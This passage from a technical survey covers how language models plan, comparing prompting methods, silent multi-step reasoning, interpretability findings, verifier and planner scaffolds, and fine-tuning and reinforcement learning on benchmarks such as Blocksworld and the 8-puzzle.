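These are GPT-4's scores. People reached about 78% on Blocksworld in an earlier test. Restating the state probably explains the difference between the last two columns. The other change, from searches written by people to random ones, is unlikely to explain it, because the two did about equally well in a separate test on the Game of 24 (71% and 70%). GPT-4 also didn't write more on Blocksworld, where its answers averaged 313 tokens with AoT+ and 367 with the original method.

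Random searches worked as examples even though random search is not a good algorithm, so GPT-4 can't have learned a clever strategy from them. More likely, the examples showed that trying, failing and going back was an acceptable way to answer, and GPT-4 used its existing ability to pick promising moves. That would count as elicitation in the ordinary sense. The same prompt did not help the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which scored 5% on Blocksworld, while the largest scored 77%.

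AoT+ does not resolve every objection from Stechly and colleagues. Its Blocksworld problems came from PlanBench, whose stacks are small, so the result doesn't show whether AoT+ works on tall ones. Stechly and colleagues' annotated examples also restated the state after every action and barely helped GPT-4, which suggests that restating the state isn't enough by itself, at least when there are many blocks to list.

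### Describing the task in a structured format

A prompt can also leave the method out and describe the task more carefully. Goh, Kos and Goel (2026), in *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks*, replaced the plain-English rules of Blocksworld with a description in the Task-Method-Knowledge format, or TMK, which researchers had developed for systems that explain their own behaviour. "Tasks" are goals, with the conditions that must hold before and after. "Methods" are the mechanisms that achieve them, and "knowledge" defines the objects and relations involved. The prompt writes all this in JSON, a common format for structured data in programming. Heavily simplified, the entry for one goal might look like this:

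```
{ "goal": "pick up a block",
  "given": ["block is clear", "block is on table", "hand is empty"],
  "makes": ["holding block"],
  "mechanism": "pick-up procedure" }
```

The content is close to the PDDL definition of the same action, and it explicitly links each goal to the procedure that serves it. The prompt also includes one solved example, which the researchers did not match to the problem posed.

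They used three versions of Blocksworld: one with the usual names, one with misleading names (for example, "attack" for "pick up"), and one with random strings as names.

| Model | Usual names: plain → TMK | Misleading names: plain → TMK | Random strings: plain → TMK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% → 39.7% | 0% → 3.8% | 0% → 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% → 45.3% | 0% → 5.5% | 0.8% → 4.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.7% → 57.0% | 19.1% → 16.8% | 9.3% → 27.0% |
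| o1 | 95.7% → 98.5% | 74.3% → 83.3% | 31.5% → 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.3% → 99.7% | 98.1% → 98.3% | 92.5% → 99.0% |

The jump from 31.5% to 97.3% for o1 is by far the largest. With plain text, o1 did much worse on random strings than on misleading names, and with TMK the order reversed. Goh and colleagues suggest that a code-like description shifts the model from interpreting language to manipulating symbols. Program code is full of arbitrary names, so a model trained on a lot of code has seen many strings like "qxv7" used as labels. The explanation is plausible, but they left comparisons with other structured formats to future work, so it is unclear whether the emphasis on goals matters or whether any code-like format would have worked as well.

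The TMK prompts contained a solved example, while the published plain-text scores came from prompts without one. Goh and colleagues reply that plain-text prompts did better without an example, both in earlier work and in their own samples, and that they used the better score as the baseline. This is a fair way to choose a baseline, but the example may still have helped in combination with the structured description. Testing a TMK prompt without an example would have shown whether it did.

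The grading is more of a worry. For the random-string problems, Goh and colleagues wrote new code to extract plans from the answers. It ignores stray symbols and tolerates small changes of wording, such as "object" shortened to "o". This is reasonable, since a misplaced hyphen isn't a planning error. But they don't make clear whether they regraded the plain-text answers in the same way. If o1's 31.5% came from stricter grading, then some of the improvement is due to the more lenient grading. Such slips were rare with the usual names but common with random strings, where the biggest gain appeared.

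One of their examples of a tolerated answer also contains the random string for "stack" followed by the English word "stack". If models really wrote such lines, the problem was less disguised than it seemed, because they had either recognised Blocksworld behind the strings or found the string's meaning in the prompt.

The results for GPT-5 are more trustworthy because the researchers ran the plain-text test on newer models themselves. Its failures on random strings dropped from 7.5% to 1.0%, a real improvement with little practical importance. GPT-5 solved more than nine in ten of these problems without a special format, so little of the elicitation gap remained for a better prompt to close on this benchmark.

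### Working backwards from the goal

Blocksworld offers a short list of possible actions at each step, so a model can try them one after another. In *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (October 2026), Li and Kingsford asked what happens when no such list exists. In their test, LiquidWorld, the model pours liquids between vessels to obtain given mixtures. In one problem, three vessels each hold 10 litres of a different pure liquid, and the goal is to make 5 litres of a mixture in a fourth vessel, with the three liquids in proportions of 40%, 40% and 20%. Trial and error would be hopeless in general, but simple algebra gives the amounts to pour directly, in this case 2, 2 and 1 litres.

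Their prompt adapts means-ends analysis, a method that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built into an early problem-solving program. It has the model go through a fixed cycle:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick one difference.
2. Propose an action that would reduce it, even if some details, such as the amount to pour, are still unknown.
3. If a detail is missing or a precondition fails, make that a subgoal and solve it first, using equations where necessary.
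4. Commit to the action only when nothing is missing.
5. Write out the full contents of every vessel and start again.

Li and Kingsford compared this prompt with chain of thought and AoT+ on 189 problems, with three attempts at each. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning so it would not override the method under test.

| Model | Chain of thought | AoT+ | Means-ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
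| GPT-5.4 | 74.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 94.5% |

AoT+ had more than doubled GPT-4's score on Blocksworld, but here GPT-4o did worse with it than with plain chain of thought. The failed answers suggest that a prompt demonstrating trial and error encourages the model to use it even where it doesn't suit the problem. The model guessed an amount, found that the mixture was wrong, and then made small corrections without recalculating the whole thing.

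Means-ends prompting helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 much more than GPT-5.4 on the hardest problems, which required mixing liquids in an intermediate vessel first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 33.3% with chain of thought to 87.4% with means-ends prompting. GPT-5.4 went from 28.9% to 46.5%, slightly less than the 49.1% it reached with AoT+.

Means-ends prompting typically used between 1.8 and 3.8 times as many tokens as chain of thought, so Li and Kingsford also gave chain of thought credit for any problem it solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude then scored 86.8% with chain of thought, still well below its 94.5% with means-ends prompting. GPT-5.4, however, did better with three attempts at chain of thought than with one attempt at means-ends prompting. When Li and Kingsford removed the instructions for breaking down goals, Claude scored 91.0%, and when they removed those for tracking the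 state, it scored 90.5%, so either set of instructions alone provides most of the benefit.

Built-in reasoning was off in these tests, so the scores don't measure how much GPT-5.4 or Claude would gain from the prompt in normal use. A reasoning model may already work backwards from the goal without being asked.

### Planning without writing anything down

Nearly all the successful prompts made the model write more, but the amount of writing is a poor measure of planning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that the number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used on Blocksworld problems did not rise with the number of states a search program would have to examine. This may only mean that o1-preview wasn't searching, since a solver that follows the simple Blocksworld recipe does not need more steps just because the search space is larger.

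Forbidding written reasoning is a cleaner way to find out what it contributes. A language model computes each token in a forward pass, which sends information through a fixed number of layers. A model that must answer immediately has to do all its planning in that pass, whereas one that can write intermediate results first can use them as input to later passes.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the difference with star graphs. A star graph has a central point from which several branches of equal length extend. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, with random numbers as the names of the points, together with the centre and the end point of one branch. It must name the first point on the way from the centre to that end. Here is a small case with two branches of three points each:

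```
Connections: 9-4, 7-5, 1-8, 2-9, 5-1, 7-2
Centre: 7     Target: 4
```

The centre is connected to 5 and 2, and nothing about those two points reveals which is right. The solver has to trace the connections back from the target: 4 is joined to 9, 9 to 2, and 2 to the centre, so the answer is 2. Every extra point on the branches adds a step. With $k$ branches, a guess among the centre's neighbours is right $1/k$ of the time, so Xu and colleagues rescaled accuracy into a skill score:

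$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. A model got credit for a given depth if it did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so it need not be reliable at that depth.

GPT-4o reached a depth of four steps when simply asked for an immediate answer. After fine-tuning on 100 examples of a single depth, it solved five-step problems almost perfectly for most numbers of branches, but at six steps it was guessing. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off, managed five steps without examples and seven with three examples in the prompt, though its average skill with examples was 0.63 at six steps, so it was making many mistakes by then. A network with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch, learned three steps, only two fewer than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, which is vastly larger.

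Xu and colleagues removed this difficulty by training open Qwen models, with between 7 and 32 billion weights, to write the path from the target back towards the centre before answering. After only about 20 rounds of weight updates, these models solved 20-step problems, the longest anyone tried, almost without error. The smallest of them, Qwen 2.5-7B, had learned to solve problems of only three steps when it had to answer immediately. When a model writes out the path, it needs only one lookup for each token, in which it finds the connection that contains the last point and names its other end.

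This comparison changes two things at the same moment, however. The models that wrote could use their notes, but they had also learned from examples that spelled out every step. The models that answered at once saw only final answers and had to discover the method for themselves. Other evidence helps to separate the two effects:

- Models trained only on five-step problems did better than chance on problems with up to eight steps, even though training directly on six, seven or eight steps taught them nothing. They could carry out the method further than they could discover it.
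- When the tiny network first learned to write the path and then had to do without more and more of it, it ended up solving six steps silently on graphs with two branches. On graphs with more branches it got no further than before.
- Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned at least 15 silent steps from a mixture of shallow and deep problems.

So the low ceiling mostly reflects what models discover from final answers alone. With the right training, models can plan silently to a greater depth, though writing the steps out is far easier to learn. GPT-4o's ceiling was measured with a small training set, and GPT-5.4's with prompting alone, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it. Solving a star graph also requires only repeating one operation, so the depths don't translate directly into a number of steps for tasks where the operations vary.

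When the fine-tuned models failed beyond their trained depth, they often named a point on the correct branch but too far out. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of the errors were of this kind. The models had apparently begun to trace the path back from the target but could not trace it far enough.

### Signs of planning inside the network

Researchers can also look for silent planning directly, by examining the activity inside a network while it writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the best-known case, Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that an internal feature (a recurring pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) standing for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the line. When they altered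 this activity, Claude ended the line with a different word. It also changed the words leading up to the ending, which shows that the intended ending shaped them.

Hanna and Ameisen define a model as planning silently if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word (forward planning) and a suitable lead-in (backward planning). They tested open Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun in some form. Only models with at least 14 billion weights did this consistently. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them where the model had failed made it more likely.

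This is planning one word ahead. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often had a rhyme ready in advance, but even the larger ones seldom wrote the line to lead up to it. A couplet requires holding on to one target, while a star graph requires a chain of dependent steps. Still, both kinds of study find that models plan silently, though only a short way ahead.

The evidence also depends heavily on the method. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama model families. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the rhyme from a model's internal activity at the line break, before the second line had begun. The probes worked well in the largest model of each family, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

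To test whether models use the activity at the line break to choose a rhyme, Ma and Rui copied that activity from one poem into another with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, at the most effective layer, 63% of the second lines then ended with the transplanted rhyme. This rough estimate comes from only five pairs of poems, but the effect was close to zero in every other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Those models depended throughout on the last word of the first line. If that word was "fright", they could use it to produce the rhyme at the end of the second line, without selecting "night" in advance.

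## Scaffolds that check plans, search and call tools

A model that writes out its reasoning can still record a false state and carry on from it. A scaffold can catch such errors, because an ordinary program can keep track of the state, apply the rules or run a search, and then call the model again with the result. Most planning scaffolds follow one of five designs:

| Design | What the model receives | What the model does | What the program does | Where it breaks |
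|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act and observe | The task, examples and everything that has happened so far | Names the next action, often after a written thought | Carries out the action and reports the result | The model repeats itself or makes a mistake it can't undo |
| Search over branches | A partial solution | Suggests next steps and rates them | Keeps the best-rated partial solutions and asks again | The model gives the right branch a low rating |
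| Propose and verify | The problem and any errors found so far | Writes a complete plan | Checks the plan and returns the errors | The model never proposes a valid plan, or the checker has the wrong rules |
| Translate and solve | A description in ordinary language | Rewrites it in a formal language such as PDDL | Runs a classical planner | The translation changes or omits a fact |
| Write and run code | The rules and perhaps some sample problems | Writes a program that finds plans | Runs the program | The program has a bug or takes too long |

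### Acting one step at a time

The best-known version of "act and observe" is ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The prompt contains two solved examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, the model might write that a spray bottle is probably in a cabinet, and then write "go to cabinet 1". The game returns the contents of the cabinet, the program adds them to the context, and the model continues. The model can't write a complete plan in advance because its context doesn't yet show where the objects are.

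In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed only the examples in the prompt to find out which part of this design was responsible for its success. The table shows the share of chores each model completed, out of 134 for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the others.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
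|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Thoughts replaced with irrelevant text | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| One example from another kind of chore | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
| Both examples from another kind of chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues found that the GPT models did better with all the thoughts at the start than with thoughts and actions alternating. Every model they tested needed at least one example of the same kind of chore. They concluded that the models were imitating the examples rather than reasoning about the task.

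The collapse in the last row might also have happened because the models hadn't seen the commands they needed. The original prompt has one line of instructions and relies on the examples to show which commands exist, so a model that had to heat something might never have seen the command for heating. But missing commands can't explain why GPT-3.5 Instruct's success at putting away two objects fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one, because both tasks use the same commands. These models, now several generations old, did have trouble extending an example.

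The loop also lets a model detect failed actions, but the model may still miss them. *As Expected?* (2026) describes a scaffold in which the model predicts what it will observe before it acts. If the observation contradicts the prediction, the scaffold interrupts the plan before the error can spread. The scaffold skips this check for actions that only gather information.

### Searching over branches

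Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues published in 2023, lets a model explore several partial solutions. In the Game of 24, the model receives four numbers and suggests possible first operations. It then judges whether the numbers left after each operation could still make 24. The program keeps the five most promising options and repeats the process until all the numbers are used. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 hard games this way.

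This was far better than GPT-4's result with chain-of-thought examples. Algorithm of Thoughts soon did almost as well with the whole search in a single answer, so GPT-4 evidently didn't need an outside program to manage the branches.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that the tree in Tree of Thoughts is mainly a way of generating varied prompts, which researchers have to design separately for each problem. Repeated guessing is therefore an important comparison. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used the same 100 games, with a program checking GPT-4's arithmetic. GPT-4 found a correct answer to 5% of the games in one try, 28% in 15 independent tries and 42% in 25. Tree of Thoughts did considerably better, but it calls the model many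 times per game, so a fair comparison would have to match the number of calls.

The ratings are a weak point because a wrong rating can discard the only branch that works. GPT-4 rejected 20.7% of correct answers to the Game of 24 when Stechly and colleagues asked it to judge complete solutions, which should be easier than judging partial ones.

### Proposing a plan and checking it

LLM-Modulo, the scaffold that Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, has the language model guess a whole plan and other programs, called critics, check it. "Hard" critics check correctness. For PDDL problems, the hard critic can be VAL, the verifier described earlier. "Soft" critics assess matters such as style or a user's preferences, and can be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop continues until the plan passes every hard critic or the attempts run out.

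The Blocksworld example from earlier shows how this works. C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A model that pursues the goals in the order given might go through these attempts:

| Attempt | Proposed plan | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C | Step 5 fails because B is not clear |
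| 2 | The same first four actions, then unstack A from B, put down A, pick up B, stack B on C | Every action is allowed, but A is not on B at the end |
| 3 | The same eight actions, then pick up A, stack A on B | Valid |

The model has repaired its plan one error at a time and ended up with the ten-action detour. The feedback did not indicate that the fourth action was a bad idea.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan verifier VAL raised success to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but only to about 10% in an obfuscated version of Blocksworld. A verifier can only select from the plans a model proposes, and the models of the time rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan when the names were disguised.

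The gain could come from the feedback or just from more attempts. Stechly and colleagues separated these explanations by testing GPT-4 on 100 problems of each kind. In graph colouring, the model had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
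| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Verifier reports only right or wrong | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Verifier reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| 25 independent answers, checked by verifier | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback hardly mattered, and that the improvement came from having many guesses and a reliable verifier. This fits the three tasks where independent guesses did best, but not the fourth, Blocksworld. Reporting the first error there raised success from 60% to 87%, which was better than 25 independent answers even though the feedback loop had only 15 rounds. GPT-4 could apparently use an explanation of its mistake when it was already fairly good at the task.

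### Models that check their own plans

GPT-4 was poor at checking its own plans, even though checking a plan should be easier than finding one, since it only requires following the rules one action at a time. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found that GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems in one try, 55% when it checked and revised its own plans, and 88% when the plan validator VAL did the checking. After self-checking, 45 of the 100 final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of them.

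That figure makes GPT-4 look worse at checking than it was. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the invalid plans left at the end were mostly ones it had wrongly approved. Stechly and colleagues gave it a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans, and it accepted only 18.6% of the invalid ones. But a loop gives it repeated chances to make this error. If the errors are independent, the chance of approving at least one of five invalid plans is $1 - (1 - 0.186)^5$, or about 64%.

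GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in graph colouring and obfuscated Blocksworld, rejecting more than 95% of correct answers. Self-checking lowered the scores on those tasks because the loop discarded correct solutions and replaced them with worse ones.

The wording of the request matters a great deal. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rules and the plan but didn't tell it how to check. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. With this prompt and a majority vote among five checks, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 49.8% to 89.3% in Blocksworld. It reached 91.5% when VAL did the checking instead, so the model was almost as useful a checker as the verifier.

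Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the checking prompt, using 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks. Gemini solved about 56% of these before any self-checking, and the following shares after ten rounds:

| Checking prompt | Solved |
|---|---|
| Rules, the three steps and an instruction to verify each action | 79.5% |
| Without the rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the three steps | 64.0% |
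| Only a general request to verify by chain of thought | 57.5% |

The general request gave almost no benefit. This is good evidence of elicitation because the model and problems stayed the same and no outside verifier supplied answers during the loop. The method also raised GPT-4o's score from 42.8% to 64.2%, but it didn't help the smaller Gemma 2 27B in Blocksworld.

Newer reasoning models need less guidance. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked models to judge whether plans from PlanBench were valid. GPT-4o judged 80.4% of the plans correctly and rejected about a third of the valid ones. GPT-5 judged 99.6% correctly, even at its "low" reasoning setting. But a model may find it harder to spot errors in its own plans than in a benchmark's, since the misunderstanding that caused an error can also affect the check.

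The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares studies of arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. Self-correction had mixed and often negative effects, while outside checks or stronger feedback helped in every comparison. Planning is well suited to self-checking because the prompt can state exactly what makes each step valid.

A model that can check a plan doesn't necessarily do so. In most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the sliding-puzzle tests, it made only legal moves but ended short of the goal, so an accurate check of the final board would have caught them.

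### Handing the problem to a planner or a program

If a classical planner can solve the problem, a model may only need to translate it into the planner's input language. Liu and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 as LLM+P. A person supplies a domain file containing the rules, the model turns a description of the problem into PDDL, and a planner finds the solution. Researchers often call a model in this role a "formalizer".

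How much a scaffold helps depends on how well the model already plans. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that, across four PlanBench domains, GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% alone and 91.6% with a PDDL scaffold. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, to 100% in three domains and over 90% in the fourth. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems with or without the scaffold.

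A planner makes no errors of its own, but it can solve the wrong problem if the model describes the problem incorrectly. Suppose the model mistranslates the Blocksworld example and writes that C is on the table. The planner will return a four-action plan: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. This plan fails because A is actually under C. VAL would approve the plan if it used the same faulty file.

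Ramani and colleagues found that such errors can make formal checking less accurate than a model's direct judgement. When GPT-5 translated the plans into a formal model for a checking program, accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 99.6% for its direct answers. The 95.9% excludes the 6.9% of cases in which the translation was unusable.

The model can also write the search program. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) tests model-written Python programs meant to solve every problem in a domain. GPT-4o's programs produced plans that averaged 2.19 times the length of the shortest ones, and they most often failed by producing plans with invalid actions. In *Tycho* (2026), a scaffold for the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, the model writes a program that imitates an unfamiliar game. The scaffold tests the program against past moves, then uses it to search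 for a plan.

As with the heuristics that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for a planner, success with these designs says little about whether the model can plan unaided.

### Does the model supply only ideas?

Kambhampati and colleagues hold that language models can't plan or verify plans by themselves, but are a valuable source of ideas. In their view, a model recalls and recombines plans from its training data, which makes its suggestions plausible but unreliable, so an outside verifier has to ensure that the plans are correct. They think many people overlook this by confusing general knowledge about plans with plans that work. For example, a model can list what a wedding involves without checking whether one arrangement interferes with another.

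They also argue that the fixed amount of computation behind each token is too little to work out the answer to a hard question. This is a good argument about immediate answers, but reasoning models can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when they disguised the names in a task, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens.

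The strongest reply is that newer models do solve new planning problems without tools, as the comparison with classical planners showed. Corrêa and colleagues consider the question of whether language models can plan nearly settled. Critics of the older models had also begun to distinguish them from newer ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* describes o1 as fundamentally different from its predecessors and suggests that it might be capable of "approximate reasoning".

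The claim that models supply only ideas is therefore out of date, but the case for verifiers is still strong. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on nearly a third of the standard tasks, and a language model can't guarantee that its plan is valid, however high its average score. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) puts o1 in a loop with a verifier partly for this reason. When GPT-4 needed many attempts, much of its success depended on the verifier selecting the one that worked, whereas if a model's first plan is valid, the verifier only confirms it.

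### The 8-puzzle and the cost of asking for one move at a time

A scaffold can also take away something a model needs. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and an empty space on a 3×3 board, and no solvable position requires more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 random puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The models couldn't run code, and any valid solution counted.

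The models were tested with three prompts: the rules alone, the rules with three step-by-step solutions, and the same three puzzles with a demonstration of a search. The search chose moves using the total distance of the tiles from their places. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22% with step-by-step examples and 30% with the search examples. GPT-5-mini solved 8% with the rules alone and fewer with either set of examples. Gemini solved one puzzle in total and Llama solved none. Illegal moves were a common reason for failure.

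The models then got up to three more attempts at each puzzle they had failed, starting from the last valid board they had reached. Schepanowski and Ling ran three versions of this:

- **Repeat:** the model received the board as if it were a new puzzle, with no feedback. This was the control.
- **Specific:** the prompt also explained what had gone wrong, such as which move was illegal.
- **Suggestive:** the prompt added the length of the shortest solution from that board.

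In one run, GPT-5-mini made 13 legal moves and then tried to move tile 6, which wasn't next to the empty space. The program reported the error and returned the board as it stood before the illegal move. GPT-5-mini made six more legal moves before another illegal one, then solved the puzzle in seven moves on its next attempt. Because the program supplied the correct board after both errors, GPT-5-mini never had to track more than 13 moves in a row.

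GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% with the search examples and suggestive feedback. Its solutions took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, while the shortest solutions averaged 21 moves. GPT-5-mini and Gemini both peaked at 18% and could reach this with plain repetition, so the feedback itself wasn't always what helped. With step-by-step examples, the two GPT-5 models did worse as the feedback became more detailed.

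In the final experiment, the program, rather than the model, worked out which moves were legal. At each turn, it gave the model the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and asked for the best next move. It stopped the run after 50 moves or when a board repeated. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking looped in every run, and Gemini looped in 92% of its runs. GPT-5-mini usually used all 50 moves but made little progress.

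Schepanowski and Ling concluded that the models were bad at planning even when they didn't have to work out the legal moves. This conclusion has some support, because a model that worked out a shortest solution from scratch at every turn would have moved one step closer to the goal each time and eventually reached it. The prompt also told the models not to undo the previous move. A board can repeat only if the model undoes a move or goes round a cycle of at least 12 moves, so any shorter loop meant that the model had ignored this instruction.

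But the scaffold also made planning much harder. Each call started without any record of the planned route or the boards already visited. Solving the 8-puzzle often means moving a tile out of place to make room for another. If a model did this, the next call would include the displaced tile but not the reason for moving it, so the model might choose a different route. The prompt also required a bare number as the answer, which ruled out written notes. A reasoning model could still reason before answering, but the program didn't pass that reasoning to the next call.

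The scaffold seems to have done some harm. Its prompt was based on the rules-only prompt, so the fair comparison is with that prompt's 8%, not GPT-5-Thinking's best score of 30%. Together, the two GPT-5 models went from about 8 successes in 100 attempts to none, which is unlikely to be chance, although the starting score was too low to fall far.

The experiment therefore shows that these models couldn't find a good route from scratch at every turn, but it doesn't show how well they would have planned if given the same list of legal moves, plus a record of the boards they had visited and the route they intended to take.

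## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: drawing out an ability or adding one

A model that plans well only after training may have learned to plan, or it may already have been able to plan, but less reliably.

### Imitating valid plans

Imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning, gives the model problems with correct answers and raises the probability of each token in those answers. For planning, a classical planner can write the answers. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, generated 40,000 problems in ten domains, solved them with a planner and checked the solutions with the verifier VAL. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights.

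The model's plans were valid 82.9% of the time on new problems from the same ten domains, but never on 500 problems from two other domains. The failed plans mostly followed the rules but went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned how actions work in general, but not how to work towards an unfamiliar goal.

Small changes in format also affected performance. When Belcamino and colleagues removed the step numbers and brackets from the training plans, the Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 4%. Some of the drop may be due to unstable training, since the score in the original format went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over three passes through the data.

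Imitation also penalizes correct plans that differ from the training example. If a problem requires two separate stacks, either can come first, but the example contains only one order. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, argues that imitation can teach a model which steps tend to occur together in the examples rather than which steps lead to the goal.

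One remedy is to train on both a plan and the reasons behind it. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, did this in two stages. They first trained the model on valid and invalid plans, with an explanation of why each action was or wasn't allowed. The model then wrote its own plans, including the state before and after every action. VAL checked each step, and the training penalised the model for broken preconditions and for every fact it got wrong about the new state. The second stage ran for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the share of 100 problems per domain that Llama 3 8B solved.

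| Training | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First stage only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Both stages, VAL reports only valid or invalid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both stages, VAL explains the errors | 94% | 64% | 79% |

GPT-4 improved by similar amounts, from 35% to 91% in Blocksworld and from 3% to 59% in the obfuscated version.

It is unclear how far this training transfers. Verma and colleagues describe the test domains as unseen, but they don't name the domains they trained on, and their sample training prompts for both stages come from Blocksworld. The scores may therefore measure success on new problems in familiar domains, where Belcamino and colleagues' model also did well.

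### Rewarding plans that work

Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward doesn't need example answers, only a program that can test whether an answer is right. For planning, one round of training works like this:

1. Give the model a problem and sample several different plans.
2. Run a verifier on each plan. A valid plan earns a reward of 1 and an invalid one earns 0.
3. Compare each plan's reward with the average for that problem.
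4. Adjust the weights to make the tokens in above-average plans more probable and those in below-average plans less probable.
5. Repeat with new samples from the updated model.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x, y)]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is a plan sampled from the model $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and $r$ is the reward. A popular algorithm, GRPO, scores plan $i$ in a group by

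$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight sampled plans are valid. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each valid plan scores +1.73 and each invalid plan scores −0.58. If all eight plans fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Belcamino and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a model that had already made one pass through the imitation data, because otherwise it would almost never have earned a reward. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 78.1% of problems in the ten training domains, but still none in the other two.

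In *CARL*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and added a second reward. To calculate it, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answer with and without the constraints in the prompt, such as a traveller's budget. The more the constraints changed these probabilities, the larger the reward. They trained one model on Blocksworld and another on TravelPlanner, a test of writing itineraries that meet a user's requirements. They then tested the Blocksworld model on the household chores of AlfWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They tested the TravelPlanner model on TripCraft, a harder travel test.

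| Training | Blocksworld | TravelPlanner | AlfWorld (untrained) | WebShop (untrained) | TripCraft (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 2.2% | 21.9% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Imitation | 14.2% | 8.3% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary reward | 73.8% | 45.0% | 18.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary and constraint rewards | 77.2% | 56.1% | 21.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

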